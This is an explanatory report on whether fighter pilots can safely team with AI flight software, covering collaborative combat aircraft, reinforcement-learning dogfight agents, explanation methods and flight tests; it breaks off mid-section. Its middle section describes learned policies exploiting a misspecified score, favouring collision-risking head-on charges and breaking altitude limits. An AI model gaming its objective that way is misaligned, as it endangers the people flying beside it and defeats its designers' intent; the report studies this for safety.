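# Can fighter pilots team safely with AI they cannot fully predict?

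## What exactly would pilots be trusting?

Human-AI teaming means that people and AI systems share a task, each acting partly on its own and adjusting to the other. In fighter aviation it takes two main forms. In the first, which engineers call own-ship autonomy, software flies the pilot's own jet while the pilot does other work. In the second, the pilot directs nearby uncrewed jets that fly themselves. The US Air Force calls these jets collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), though they are often called "loyal wingmen" in older writing. Some of the software is trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher scores. A pilot's life may depend on this software, but nobody can inspect it and list what it will do in every situation.

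### The aircraft on order

In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts for two drone designs, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury, according to its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Many sources still use the prototype names, which have an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A. At the time, the service expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a nearer-term goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The planning price was about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, and officials say the actual price is lower.

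No CCA is operational yet. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, put entry into service around the end of the decade, with F-22 pilots the first to direct the aircraft from the air. The number each pilot would direct is unsettled; past proposals ranged from three to eight. Both designs have fired a missile in tests, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Funding is less settled than the production contracts suggest. General Atomics said in its November announcement, *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), that it was building aircraft with its own money while the government's funding plans mature.

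More designs may follow from the Air Force's second round, which could take up to six into its next stage and whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman effort*). Northrop Grumman has already flown a third type, the YFQ-48A, without an Air Force contract for the aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The US Navy and Marine Corps have their own programmes. Abroad, the closest counterparts include Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, and Turkey's Bayraktar Kizilelma. General Atomics plans to build variants of its jet in Germany, and European programmes are fitting autonomy software to their own prototypes (Shephard Media, *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*).

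### Four arrangements

The phrase "AI in the cockpit" is too vague to identify what a pilot would trust or distrust. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. For a fighter pilot, there are four arrangements to distinguish.

| Arrangement | Who flies | Who decides | How a failure could kill the pilot |
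|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety system | The pilot, except for a few seconds in an emergency | The pilot, except that the system alone triggers the rescue | No rescue comes when the jet is about to crash, or a needless one throws the jet into a new danger |
| Own-ship autonomy | The software | The pilot sets the task; the software picks the manoeuvres | The software flies the jet into the ground, another aircraft or an enemy's line of fire before the pilot can take over |
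| CCA under a pilot's direction | The pilot flies one jet; software flies the others | The pilot gives orders and authorises weapons; the software picks the manoeuvres | An uncrewed jet hits the pilot's, or is missing from the place where the pilot was counting on it |
| AI adviser | The pilot | The pilot, on the software's recommendation | The pilot follows bad advice, or misses a threat that the software left out |

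The US Air Force's F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. When a crash is imminent, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A pilot who relies on Auto GCAS is trusting a single manoeuvre that they can describe before take-off.

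Own-ship autonomy requires much more trust. In a dogfight, the software manoeuvres continuously and may use most of the aircraft's performance. Wood and colleagues describe how the German company Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Gripen E fighter in mock air combat against a second Gripen flown by a pilot, while a person aboard the first supervised. In the United States, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew the X-62, a test aircraft based on the F-16, in dogfighting exercises in 2023, according to FlightGlobal. Test crews are there to supervise the software, but in service the appeal of own-ship autonomy is that it frees the pilot to do something else. The only person able to catch an error may well be looking at another screen when it happens.

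With CCA, the pilot and the AI are in different aircraft. Executive Gov reported that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad tactical instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The U.S. Air Force's briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, describe the aircraft as "battle managed" in teams and not "flown". Separation gives only partial protection because the jets have to work close together. The Marine Corps said in TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* that avoiding collisions between CCA and the crewed aircraft beside them remains a major challenge. The pilot can also be in danger without a collision or malfunction. If a pilot enters defended airspace expecting two uncrewed jets to search the left side, and they turn back early, the pilot is exposed on that side and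 may not know it.

An adviser never touches the controls, so its errors reach the aircraft only through the pilot's judgement, which makes them easy to underrate. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the common objections to decision-support software. The line between adviser and CCA is also less clear than the table makes it look. Officers quoted in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026) say that CCA software may help to identify threats and recommend engagements, while people confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the shot. The same software would then be flying one aircraft and advising the pilot of another.

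### What sits inside an uncrewed jet

The software in a CCA comes in layers. The bottom layer, flight autonomy, is in effect an advanced autopilot that moves the control surfaces and handles take-off, landing and holding a flight path. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, described it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as the part tied to safety-critical software, the basic things that make sure the aircraft flies. The layer above, mission autonomy, turns a person's orders into manoeuvres. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose experimental unit is working out how to use CCA, called it "essentially the pilot in the seat".

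A pilot might enter the order "patrol this area" on a touchscreen. The mission software plans a route around any no-fly zones, spaces the aircraft out, and chooses when to turn towards a radar contact. It sends the resulting flight commands to the flight software, which moves the control surfaces to carry them out without any information about why the jet is turning.

The pilot's role differs from task to task. Hobbs and Li call a person "in the loop" when they must approve every action, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself under their supervision. A pilot directing CCA would be on the loop for manoeuvres, which come too fast to approve one at a time, and in the loop for weapons.

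Not all of this software has to be learned. Aerospace America reported that testers at Eglin Air Force Base flew XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for CCA, using "agents" that ranged from scripted rules of thumb to deep reinforcement learning. The mission layer can use either kind, and the phrase "AI pilot" doesn't specify which, though the human pilot would want to know. Engineers can read a hand-written rule and say when it will apply. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training. It is usually a neural network and is opaque, meaning that the person relying on it cannot tell why it chose an action by examining its inner workings.

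The Air Force has deliberately kept the layers apart. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture is a published standard for the connection between mission software and aircraft. Smith (2026) explains in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the standard lets the service change the mission software without affecting airworthiness. In early 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice software in flight.

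This separation partly reassures a pilot flying alongside. The flight layer keeps the jet controllable, but a controllable jet can still fly into its neighbour if the layer above directs it there. Jensen compares early work on mission autonomy to teaching a student to stay in their space and avoid other aircraft. So the human pilot's safety depends at least partly on the upper layer, which will also change most often.

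It is not yet clear whose software that will be. Six companies are in the Air Force's pool of suppliers, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing directly. The service plans to name a primary provider by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The winning product will also keep changing. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Jensen aims to fly, criticise what the software did, and fly again the next day with a corrected version. This is a good way to remove faults, but it also means that a pilot's fifty flights with last month's version are weaker evidence about today's.

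### Flight lead and wingman

Fighter pilots already trust their lives to other pilots whose minds they cannot read. They fly in formations, the smallest of which is a pair made up of a flight lead and a wingman. The lead chooses the route and tactics, and decides when to attack and when to go home. The wingman supports the lead by carrying out duties the two agree on before take-off, typically holding a set position, searching a set part of the sky and staying out of the lead's way. Pilots learn the supporting role early. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, student naval aviators first fly as wingmen in the T-6 Texan II, a training aircraft.

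Pilots rely on agreed duties because they have so little time to check on each other. At 450 knots a jet covers about 230 metres every second. A lead who keeps looking round for the wingman can't watch the enemy, and one who turns hard assumes that the space inside the turn is empty. In larger groups, planners likewise give each flight a block of altitude to stay in, and everyone else assumes that the flight is there and nowhere else. Officers on the panel that Cantwell reported said that trust in CCA must therefore extend beyond the pilot giving the orders to every crew sharing the airspace, most of whom will have no control over the uncrewed jets.

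A lead can trust a wingman without foreseeing every movement. A good wingman has to improvise constantly, but the lead can predict that the wingman will stay within the agreed duties, and will say so on the radio if forced to break them. This is a more reasonable standard for software than complete predictability, and it is close to what people in the field have proposed. The Mitchell Institute's *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022) recommended that CCA work with people in ways modelled on proven interactions within human combat teams. Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, told TWZ in *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that aviators must be able to trust a drone wingman as much as a human one.

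Two pilots from the same air force have had similar training, share a fear of dying, and can question each other after landing, so when a human wingman does something odd, the lead can usually guess why. The lead has much less basis for guessing why a learned policy did something odd, which weakens the comparison.

### Trust and trustworthiness

"I trust it" can describe either the speaker or the system, so it helps to distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at risk. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs in a given situation. It can vary by situation because the same software might hold formation very well but be poor at determining when to break off an attack. Hobbs and Li say that designing a trusted AI may be practically impossible, and that the realistic aim is trusted use of it.

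Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is relying on the system in a situation it handles badly. For example, a pilot whose jet has flown itself faultlessly through forty practice fights might look down during the next one to study the radar picture. If the opponent uses tactics unlike any in the software's training, the software may fly the jet into a dive that the pilot notices too late to recover from.

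Undertrust is the reverse, when a person refuses to rely on the system even where it would do better than they would. Hobbs and Li report that a pilot in one study of an automatic ground collision avoidance system said a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. If a pilot did that after one needless pull-up and later lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system would be off when it could have prevented a crash.

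The same pilot could make both errors within a month. Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly once it makes a mistake. Neither the assumption nor the reaction to one mistake depends much on how the system performs across the situations that matter. To calibrate trust, a pilot needs some idea of where the software performs well and where it doesn't. A briefing can supply most of that for a rescue system with one manoeuvre, but a learned policy has no fixed list of manoeuvres for a briefing to cover.

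## Why is a learned pilot hard to predict, and do explanations help?

A briefing can't list a learned policy's manoeuvres because nobody wrote them. Engineers decide what information the software receives, which controls it can move and how to score the results, and the software learns its manoeuvres through training. Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2020 dogfighting competition is a good example because Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) described its design in unusual detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

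### How a network learns to dogfight

The task was a simulated gun fight between two F-16s. Fifty times per simulated second, the policy received numbers describing its own jet's position, speed, acceleration, attitude (the directions in which it was pointing and tilting), fuel and thrust, along with the opponent's position, speed, attitude and remaining health. It returned four numbers, which set the throttle and the controls that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. It computed them with a neural network, a large set of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, so the flying is more or less random at first.

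Training a network requires a score to improve. In the competition's simulator, a jet damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, with more damage at shorter range. A jet lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. An untrained network would almost never hold its nose on a moving target, so it would rarely score and have little to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards and penalties along the way. With advice from fighter pilots, they gave points for getting behind the opponent and took points away for flying too low or straying into the opponent's line of fire.

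The network then fought tens of thousands of engagements, while the training algorithm adjusted its weights to make actions that had led to higher scores more likely. Its early opponents followed simple scripts. Later, it also fought older versions of the same software, a method called self-play. Some of Lockheed's networks took up to a month to train. Heron Systems, a small company in the same competition, trained its agent in billions of simulated dogfights against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

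Engineers call the quantity that training tries to maximise the expected discounted reward. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, give the formula for simulated air combat. Written out term by term, it is:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀ is the score at the first step, r₁ the score at the next, and so on. E is the average over all the ways the fight could go, because opponents and starting positions vary. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points worth less than early ones. Lockheed set it at 0.99, with fifty steps a second, so a point earned one second from now counts for about 61% of a point earned immediately, and a point ten seconds away counts for less than 1%.

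After training, the engineers freeze the weights. Lockheed's finished pilot consisted of four networks. One steered for a position behind the opponent, two specialised in shooting (one more aggressively than the other), and ten times a second the fourth chose which of these to use. Each of the first three had a layer of 12,288 artificial neurons. An engineer can print out every weight, but no weight corresponds to a rule such as "break left if he is behind you", so the engineer cannot predict the jet's next move by reading them.

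Given exactly the same inputs, a frozen network will normally produce the same outputs, so engineers can place it in a chosen situation and see what it does. They can't test every situation, and a result may not hold in another situation that looks almost identical. When Pope and colleagues ran their networks on a different type of graphics processor, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. With fifty decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew enough during a fight to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. In real flight no two situations match that closely, so a pilot may be able to learn a network's habits but not predict its exact path.

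### A sensible score and a bad tactic

Reward shaping often encourages behaviour that the designers didn't intend, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a designer wants a jet that works its way behind an opponent and then shoots. The score gives one point for each second that the gun is on target, and a point loses 5% of its value for each second of delay. Two tactics are available:

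- **Charge head-on.** The gun is on target for the first two seconds, which is worth 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 points. One charge in twenty ends in a collision.
- **Get behind the opponent.** This takes twenty seconds of manoeuvring, followed by five seconds on target. Discounting shrinks the five points to 1.62.

Training will favour the charge, because the designer gave collisions no score. If a collision after two seconds carries a penalty of 10 points, the charge's score falls to about 1.50 and the patient attack scores higher. With a 5-point penalty, the charge still scores higher. So the designer has to think of the penalty and get its size right, and no error message will appear if they fail at either.

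Lockheed's two shooting networks learned something similar. The aiming part of their score did not depend on the direction of attack, and Pope and colleagues report that both networks learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. This was an advantage in that competition because a head-on hit counted as much as any other.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The competition was the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The easiest, called Zombie, flew straight and level, and the hardest had learned by self-play. Eight teams began work in September 2019. At the first trial that November, according to Aviation Week, the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft.

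In the August 2020 final, Heron's agent beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a human F-16 pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, who had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the jet. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with replica controls. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy squadron commander counted fifteen valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0.

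Heron's agent won with much the same tactic as in the made-up example. It turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew roughly what to expect, but that wasn't enough to beat it. In the fifth fight Banger survived the opening passes and took the fight down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier agents had broken the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had trained that weakness out, and the agent won again.

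Several features of the simulation made the head-on attack possible. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, with no sensor errors or gaps. It didn't have to decide when to fire, because it only had to keep the opponent inside the cone. Neither side felt the forces of a hard turn, which would have exhausted a pilot in a real jet.

The simulation also left out the safety rules of real practice fights, which require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid head-on gunshots. Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft were routinely breaking these rules. The rules wouldn't apply in a real fight, but they shape how people fight. The Navy commander pointed out that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to aim, judge the shot and fire while also avoiding the other aircraft, and that most aviators aren't in the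 habit of trying it because they can't practise it. Keeping a distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce extremely precise flying when that flying earns a higher score. It is weaker evidence about a fight with real sensors, and almost no evidence about whether such an agent would be safe to fly beside, because nobody scored the agents on that. A human pilot will avoid passing 100 feet from a friend's cockpit even if the briefing never mentions it, whereas a learned policy will avoid such passes only if something in its training discourages them.

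### Smart, lost or broken

Test pilots habitually stop when a machine surprises them. According to *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), this habit is a poor fit for CCA. Maj. Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA (a YFQ-42A), writes that its behaviour can be both unexpected and correct, so the operator has to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken". The agent may also be in a situation its training didn't cover.

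Sometimes the software finds a better move than the human foresaw. Heron's gun attack was an example, at least under the simulator's rules. After losing to it, Banger said an autonomous aircraft would be welcome to take that shot at a real enemy. Selmonaj and colleagues treat unfamiliar manoeuvres as a benefit because human pilots can learn from them.

At other times the situation lies outside the training conditions, the range of situations the policy met during training. An ordinary policy network still puts out a command, since it has no separate output for "unfamiliar". Real sensors create many such situations. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the software in the X-62 tests received the opponent's data directly. An uncrewed jet in combat would have to rely on its own sensors. Radar warning receivers can report threats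 that aren't there, infrared trackers can lose a target against the sky, and a jet without GPS may misjudge its position by a growing margin. A policy that performed very well on clean data may behave quite differently on these inputs.

Finally, the system may simply have a fault, such as a bug in an update, a broken sensor or a score that lacks a needed penalty. Search points out that a bug in the newest update could cause an agent to make a mistake even after ten thousand years of flawless practice.

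From the cockpit, these three causes can look the same. In the first live flight of the autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on a map, and work out which way to turn to stay there. This would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision if it turned unexpectedly again. Search doesn't say what caused the turn, and didn't need to know in the moment, because the planned heading was a safe response to any of the three causes. The test crew also had an expert on call, which a pilot in combat would not have.

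The other example in Search, a patrol, is harder because the surprise may be useful. Suppose one corner of the patrol area becomes unavailable. A human would adjust the route without much thought. The agent might instead cut the corner, leaving the boundary early to cover more ground. The pilot sees only an uncrewed jet turning earlier than expected, and the best response depends on why it turned.

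| Why the jet turned early | What may have happened | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| A better move | The shorter route lets it search more of the area | Leave it alone, and adjust the plan around it |
| Outside its training conditions | It trained on rectangular areas, and this one now has five sides | Give it a simpler area, and expect other odd turns |
| A plain fault | An update stored the new boundary wrongly | Take it off the task, and warn everyone using the same version |

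If pilots override every surprising action, they lose the improvisation that Search describes as the reason to buy such aircraft, but accepting them all eventually means accepting a fault. Search recommends a manual to help operators tell useful improvisation from faults. Many researchers hope that explaining the software's choices will be a more direct remedy.

### Three ways to explain a policy

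*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single action. Three approaches to explanation matter most for a pilot.

One way to explain a learned pilot's decisions is to measure which inputs mattered. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer a simulated aircraft across a square map 40 nautical miles on each side, with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the network estimated the future score for turning left, turning right or going straight. The researchers then calculated how much the highest estimate would change if each input changed slightly. Early in the flight, the no-fly zone and the target both mattered. The zone's coordinates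 mattered most as the aircraft passed close to it, and the target mattered most on the final approach.

This is somewhat reassuring, but a large effect shows only that the estimate is sensitive to the no-fly zone, not that the aircraft will avoid it. An aircraft about to fly into the zone could produce the same chart. In the set-up Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the zone was always in the same place, so little in the training would have taught the network what moving the zone would do.

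Another approach is to train a simpler model to imitate the policy. Saulières lists 34 such works, half of them using decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. A tree for a dogfight might check whether the opponent is ahead, then whether it is within 3,000 feet, and end at "shoot". Pilots could study the tree before a flight, but the policy would still fly the aircraft, and the tree only approximates it. If the tree matches the policy 98% of the time and the policy makes ten decisions a second, the two will disagree about once every five seconds on average. The disagreements are also likely to cluster in rare situations, where there were few examples to train the tree on and the pilot most needs it to be right.

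Engineers can avoid the mismatch by making the policy itself readable, for example as a set of rules, though simple models may perform worse. They can also make it partly readable by splitting it into named parts, as Lockheed did. A display could then show that the agent had switched from positioning to aggressive shooting. The pilot would know which part was active but not why, and at ten choices a second, the label might change too fast to read.

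The remaining approach, counterfactual explanation, is to find what would have changed the choice. In the patrol example, a useful answer would be "it would have followed the boundary if the area had still been rectangular". *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tried a basic version on a toy fighter in a two-dimensional simulation. Over 1,000 test episodes, it compared the average reward for the actions the agent chose with the reward the agent would have received for the alternatives. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting scored better than any alternative, and slowing down generally scored badly.

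This analysis describes the agent's general habits, which may help an engineer, but it can't explain why the agent made a particular turn. It also inherits any mistake in the score. In the made-up example with no collision penalty, it would rank charging head-on as the best choice.

### What happens when people use the explanations

Explanations can help people understand an agent. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested a more advanced counterfactual method on 70 members of the public. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and had to pick the cause from sixteen possible answers. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw, beside each snapshot, a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the robot to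 act correctly. That group understood the failures significantly better.

Explanations can also help people predict an agent's actions, which is closer to what a pilot needs. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants guessed an agent's next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and guessed again. Their accuracy rose sharply, and the explanations worked about as well as ones written by human experts. The results were less encouraging in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), where people's predictions varied in accuracy and didn't improve with practice, and different kinds of explanation helped in different situations.

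Singh and colleagues found that the explanations increased people's trust, although the robot had failed in all four scenarios. This should worry an air force, because an explanation that reassures pilots about a policy without helping them spot when it performs badly could do harm. Understanding why an agent fails is valuable, but it ought to make a person more selective about relying on it.

### The two-second problem

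Explanations take time to understand. Half the participants in Singh and colleagues' study needed 21 minutes or more to get through four scenarios and three short questionnaires. In *Why?* (2021), which tested visual explanations of an agent's behaviour, average times ranged from about 40 to 58 seconds per task. At 450 knots, a jet covers more than nine kilometres in 40 seconds. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes recording how long people take to answer as well as whether they can predict the agent.

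Faster computers won't remove the bottleneck, because it is the pilot's time and attention. Suppose a pilot has two seconds to decide whether to override the software. Hearing a ten-word sentence takes three or four seconds. In two seconds, a policy like Lockheed's would issue a hundred control commands and could switch between its networks twenty times, so an explanation of the first command would already be out of date. Listening also uses attention the pilot needs to judge the distance to the other aircraft. The pilot therefore has to act on something they already know, such as a limit the jet must not cross.

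Before a flight, pilots and engineers have time to ask what would make the agent abandon its patrol and to test the answers in a simulator. After a flight, they can replay an odd turn and look for its cause. Mehmeti and colleagues note that Europe's aviation safety agency already distinguishes between the explanations needed by developers, by users during operation and for later review. The explanation has to match the version of the software that is flying.

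In-flight explanations can still help when the pilot has more than two seconds to decide. A pilot whose uncrewed jet cuts a corner forty kilometres away may have a minute to find out why. Even then, less explanation is usually better. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, reports that teams often prefer an AI that doesn't explain itself continuously. Explanations helped more when they were triggered by something specific, such as low confidence or a high-risk action. For the patrol, a message such as "leaving boundary, back in 40 seconds" might be enough. It doesn't give a reason for the turn, but the pilot can check it against the plan and see whether anyone is in the way.

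### Nobody can read a wingman's mind either

A sceptical pilot might reply that this standard is too high, since flight leads already rely on wingmen whose thinking they can't see into and whose explanations of their mistakes can be incomplete or wrong. If that is acceptable in a person, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a machine.

The reply is right about opacity, and in one respect software is easier to get to know than a new lieutenant, because engineers can test it more thoroughly. They can put the same frozen policy through thousands of versions of tomorrow's patrol and count how often it leaves the area. Search similarly argues that an agent may look random but has tendencies that testers can measure, and suggests giving operators a map of how reliable it is at each task.

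A learned policy lacks the common sense and shared training that a lead counts on in a wingman. The lead can assume that a human who has learned to patrol a rectangle can also patrol a five-sided area, but can't assume this of a learned policy. Search suggests that an agent trained for close air support, which means attacking targets near friendly troops, might adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangular area than to the same mission in an area of another shape, which is the reverse of what a pilot would expect from a human.

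Four jets running the same policy could also all misread a boundary in the same way. If one human wingman misunderstands a boundary, the others will probably get it right, and the lead may hear about the error on the radio. A lead who had flown with one of the AI jets for months would know a good deal about the other three, but would have no independent check on any of them.

So pilots could reasonably fly with a policy whose workings they can't read, but they would need different reasons to rely on it than they have for relying on a person. Test results can give them some of those reasons if the tests resemble the flight. Ten thousand simulated patrols with perfect sensor data are weak evidence of how the policy will behave when the radar picture is wrong, which is one reason to test it in real aircraft.

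## What have flight tests of AI-flown fighters shown?

Since December 2022, flight tests have produced good evidence on how well AI flies, some on whether it can work from real sensors, a little on whether it carries out orders, and almost none on whether it works well with a pilot who is busy with something else. A pilot deciding whether to rely on AI would want to know all four.

| Test | Flying skill | Sensing | Obedience to orders | Teamwork with a busy pilot |
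|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| HAVE REMY, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Yes | One live sensor | No | No |
| DARPA's AI-flown F-16, 2026 | Basic control so far | Planned | No | No |
| Centaur in a Gripen E, 2025 | Yes, on Saab's account | Yes, with outside help | No | Firing cues only |
| F-22 directing a YFQ-44A, 2026 | Details undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes | No measurements released |

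### The X-62A dogfights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Software trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, in the DARPA programme that had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. DefenseScoop (2024) counted 21 test flights from then to September 2023. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major issues in the first flights but some differences from the simulations (DARPA release in I-Connect007, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*).

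In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in a series of trials over a couple of weeks. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the crews started with defensive manoeuvres and gradually built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from colliding. The safety pilots aboard could take the controls back from the software but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler did not make this claim for all 21 flights.

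The AI flew the X-62A much more safely than agents had flown in the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials, where the winner came within 100 feet of a collision. Engineers wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and DARPA said the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. So learned software can fight at close range without flying as recklessly as earlier agents did in simulation, at least in planned engagements with a safety pilot aboard.

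Officials withheld the win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. That is fair as far as safety goes, because an agent could win every fight and still be dangerous to fly beside. But a pilot who might depend on the software in a real fight would want to know the record. The main public hint came about two dozen flights later, when Fortune (2024) reported, without giving figures, that some versions of the software were already beating human pilots.

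The dogfights didn't test sensing, because the software received its opponent's data directly. They didn't test teamwork either, since the safety pilot's job was to watch the software.

### Evading simulated missiles

HAVE REMY, a 2025 Test Pilot School project with Lockheed Martin, examined whether skills learned in a simple simulator carry over to a real jet. Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them to evade missiles in simplified simulations that randomly varied details, such as how the aircraft responds to its controls, from one practice run to the next. An agent that can handle many slightly inaccurate versions of an F-16 is more likely to handle the real one.

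Participants told Aerospace America that the best agents moved up through increasingly realistic simulators, and that at least five went on to fly the aircraft, in about half a dozen flights that autumn. On each flight, a two-person crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet in response to a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the missile hit or missed, or when the agent went outside the safety limits.

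Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to fighter pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, but some were strange. 1st Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, recalled that one agent, to go left, banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which lifted the crew out of their seats. People tolerate much less force in that direction than when a turn presses them down, and a pilot floating against the straps would find it hard to take over. When AI flies the pilot's own aircraft, its training score therefore has to cover keeping the pilot fit to fly.

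Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reported more than 100 test points, or planned runs, but didn't say how many missiles the agents evaded. Participants said the aim was to learn whether the agents flew the real jet much as they had flown the simulated one, not to count evasions, because some of the missiles were impossible to avoid. All the participants said the agents did fly similarly. This is a more modest result than a Lockheed executive's claim to Defense One (2026) that the aircraft had responded in a way that would keep the pilot alive. HAVE REMY tested flying skill rather than the ability to find missiles, since the agents received clean missile warnings as data.

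### One live sensor

In April 2026 the X-62A finally had to find its target. For HAVE HEAT, another Test Pilot School project, it carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. The AI used the pod's live data to fly the jet into position against a crewed T-38, a training aircraft. In the earlier dogfights, human operators had locked onto the target, whereas here the AI did so itself, an Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. (A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tried out safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within set limits, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.)

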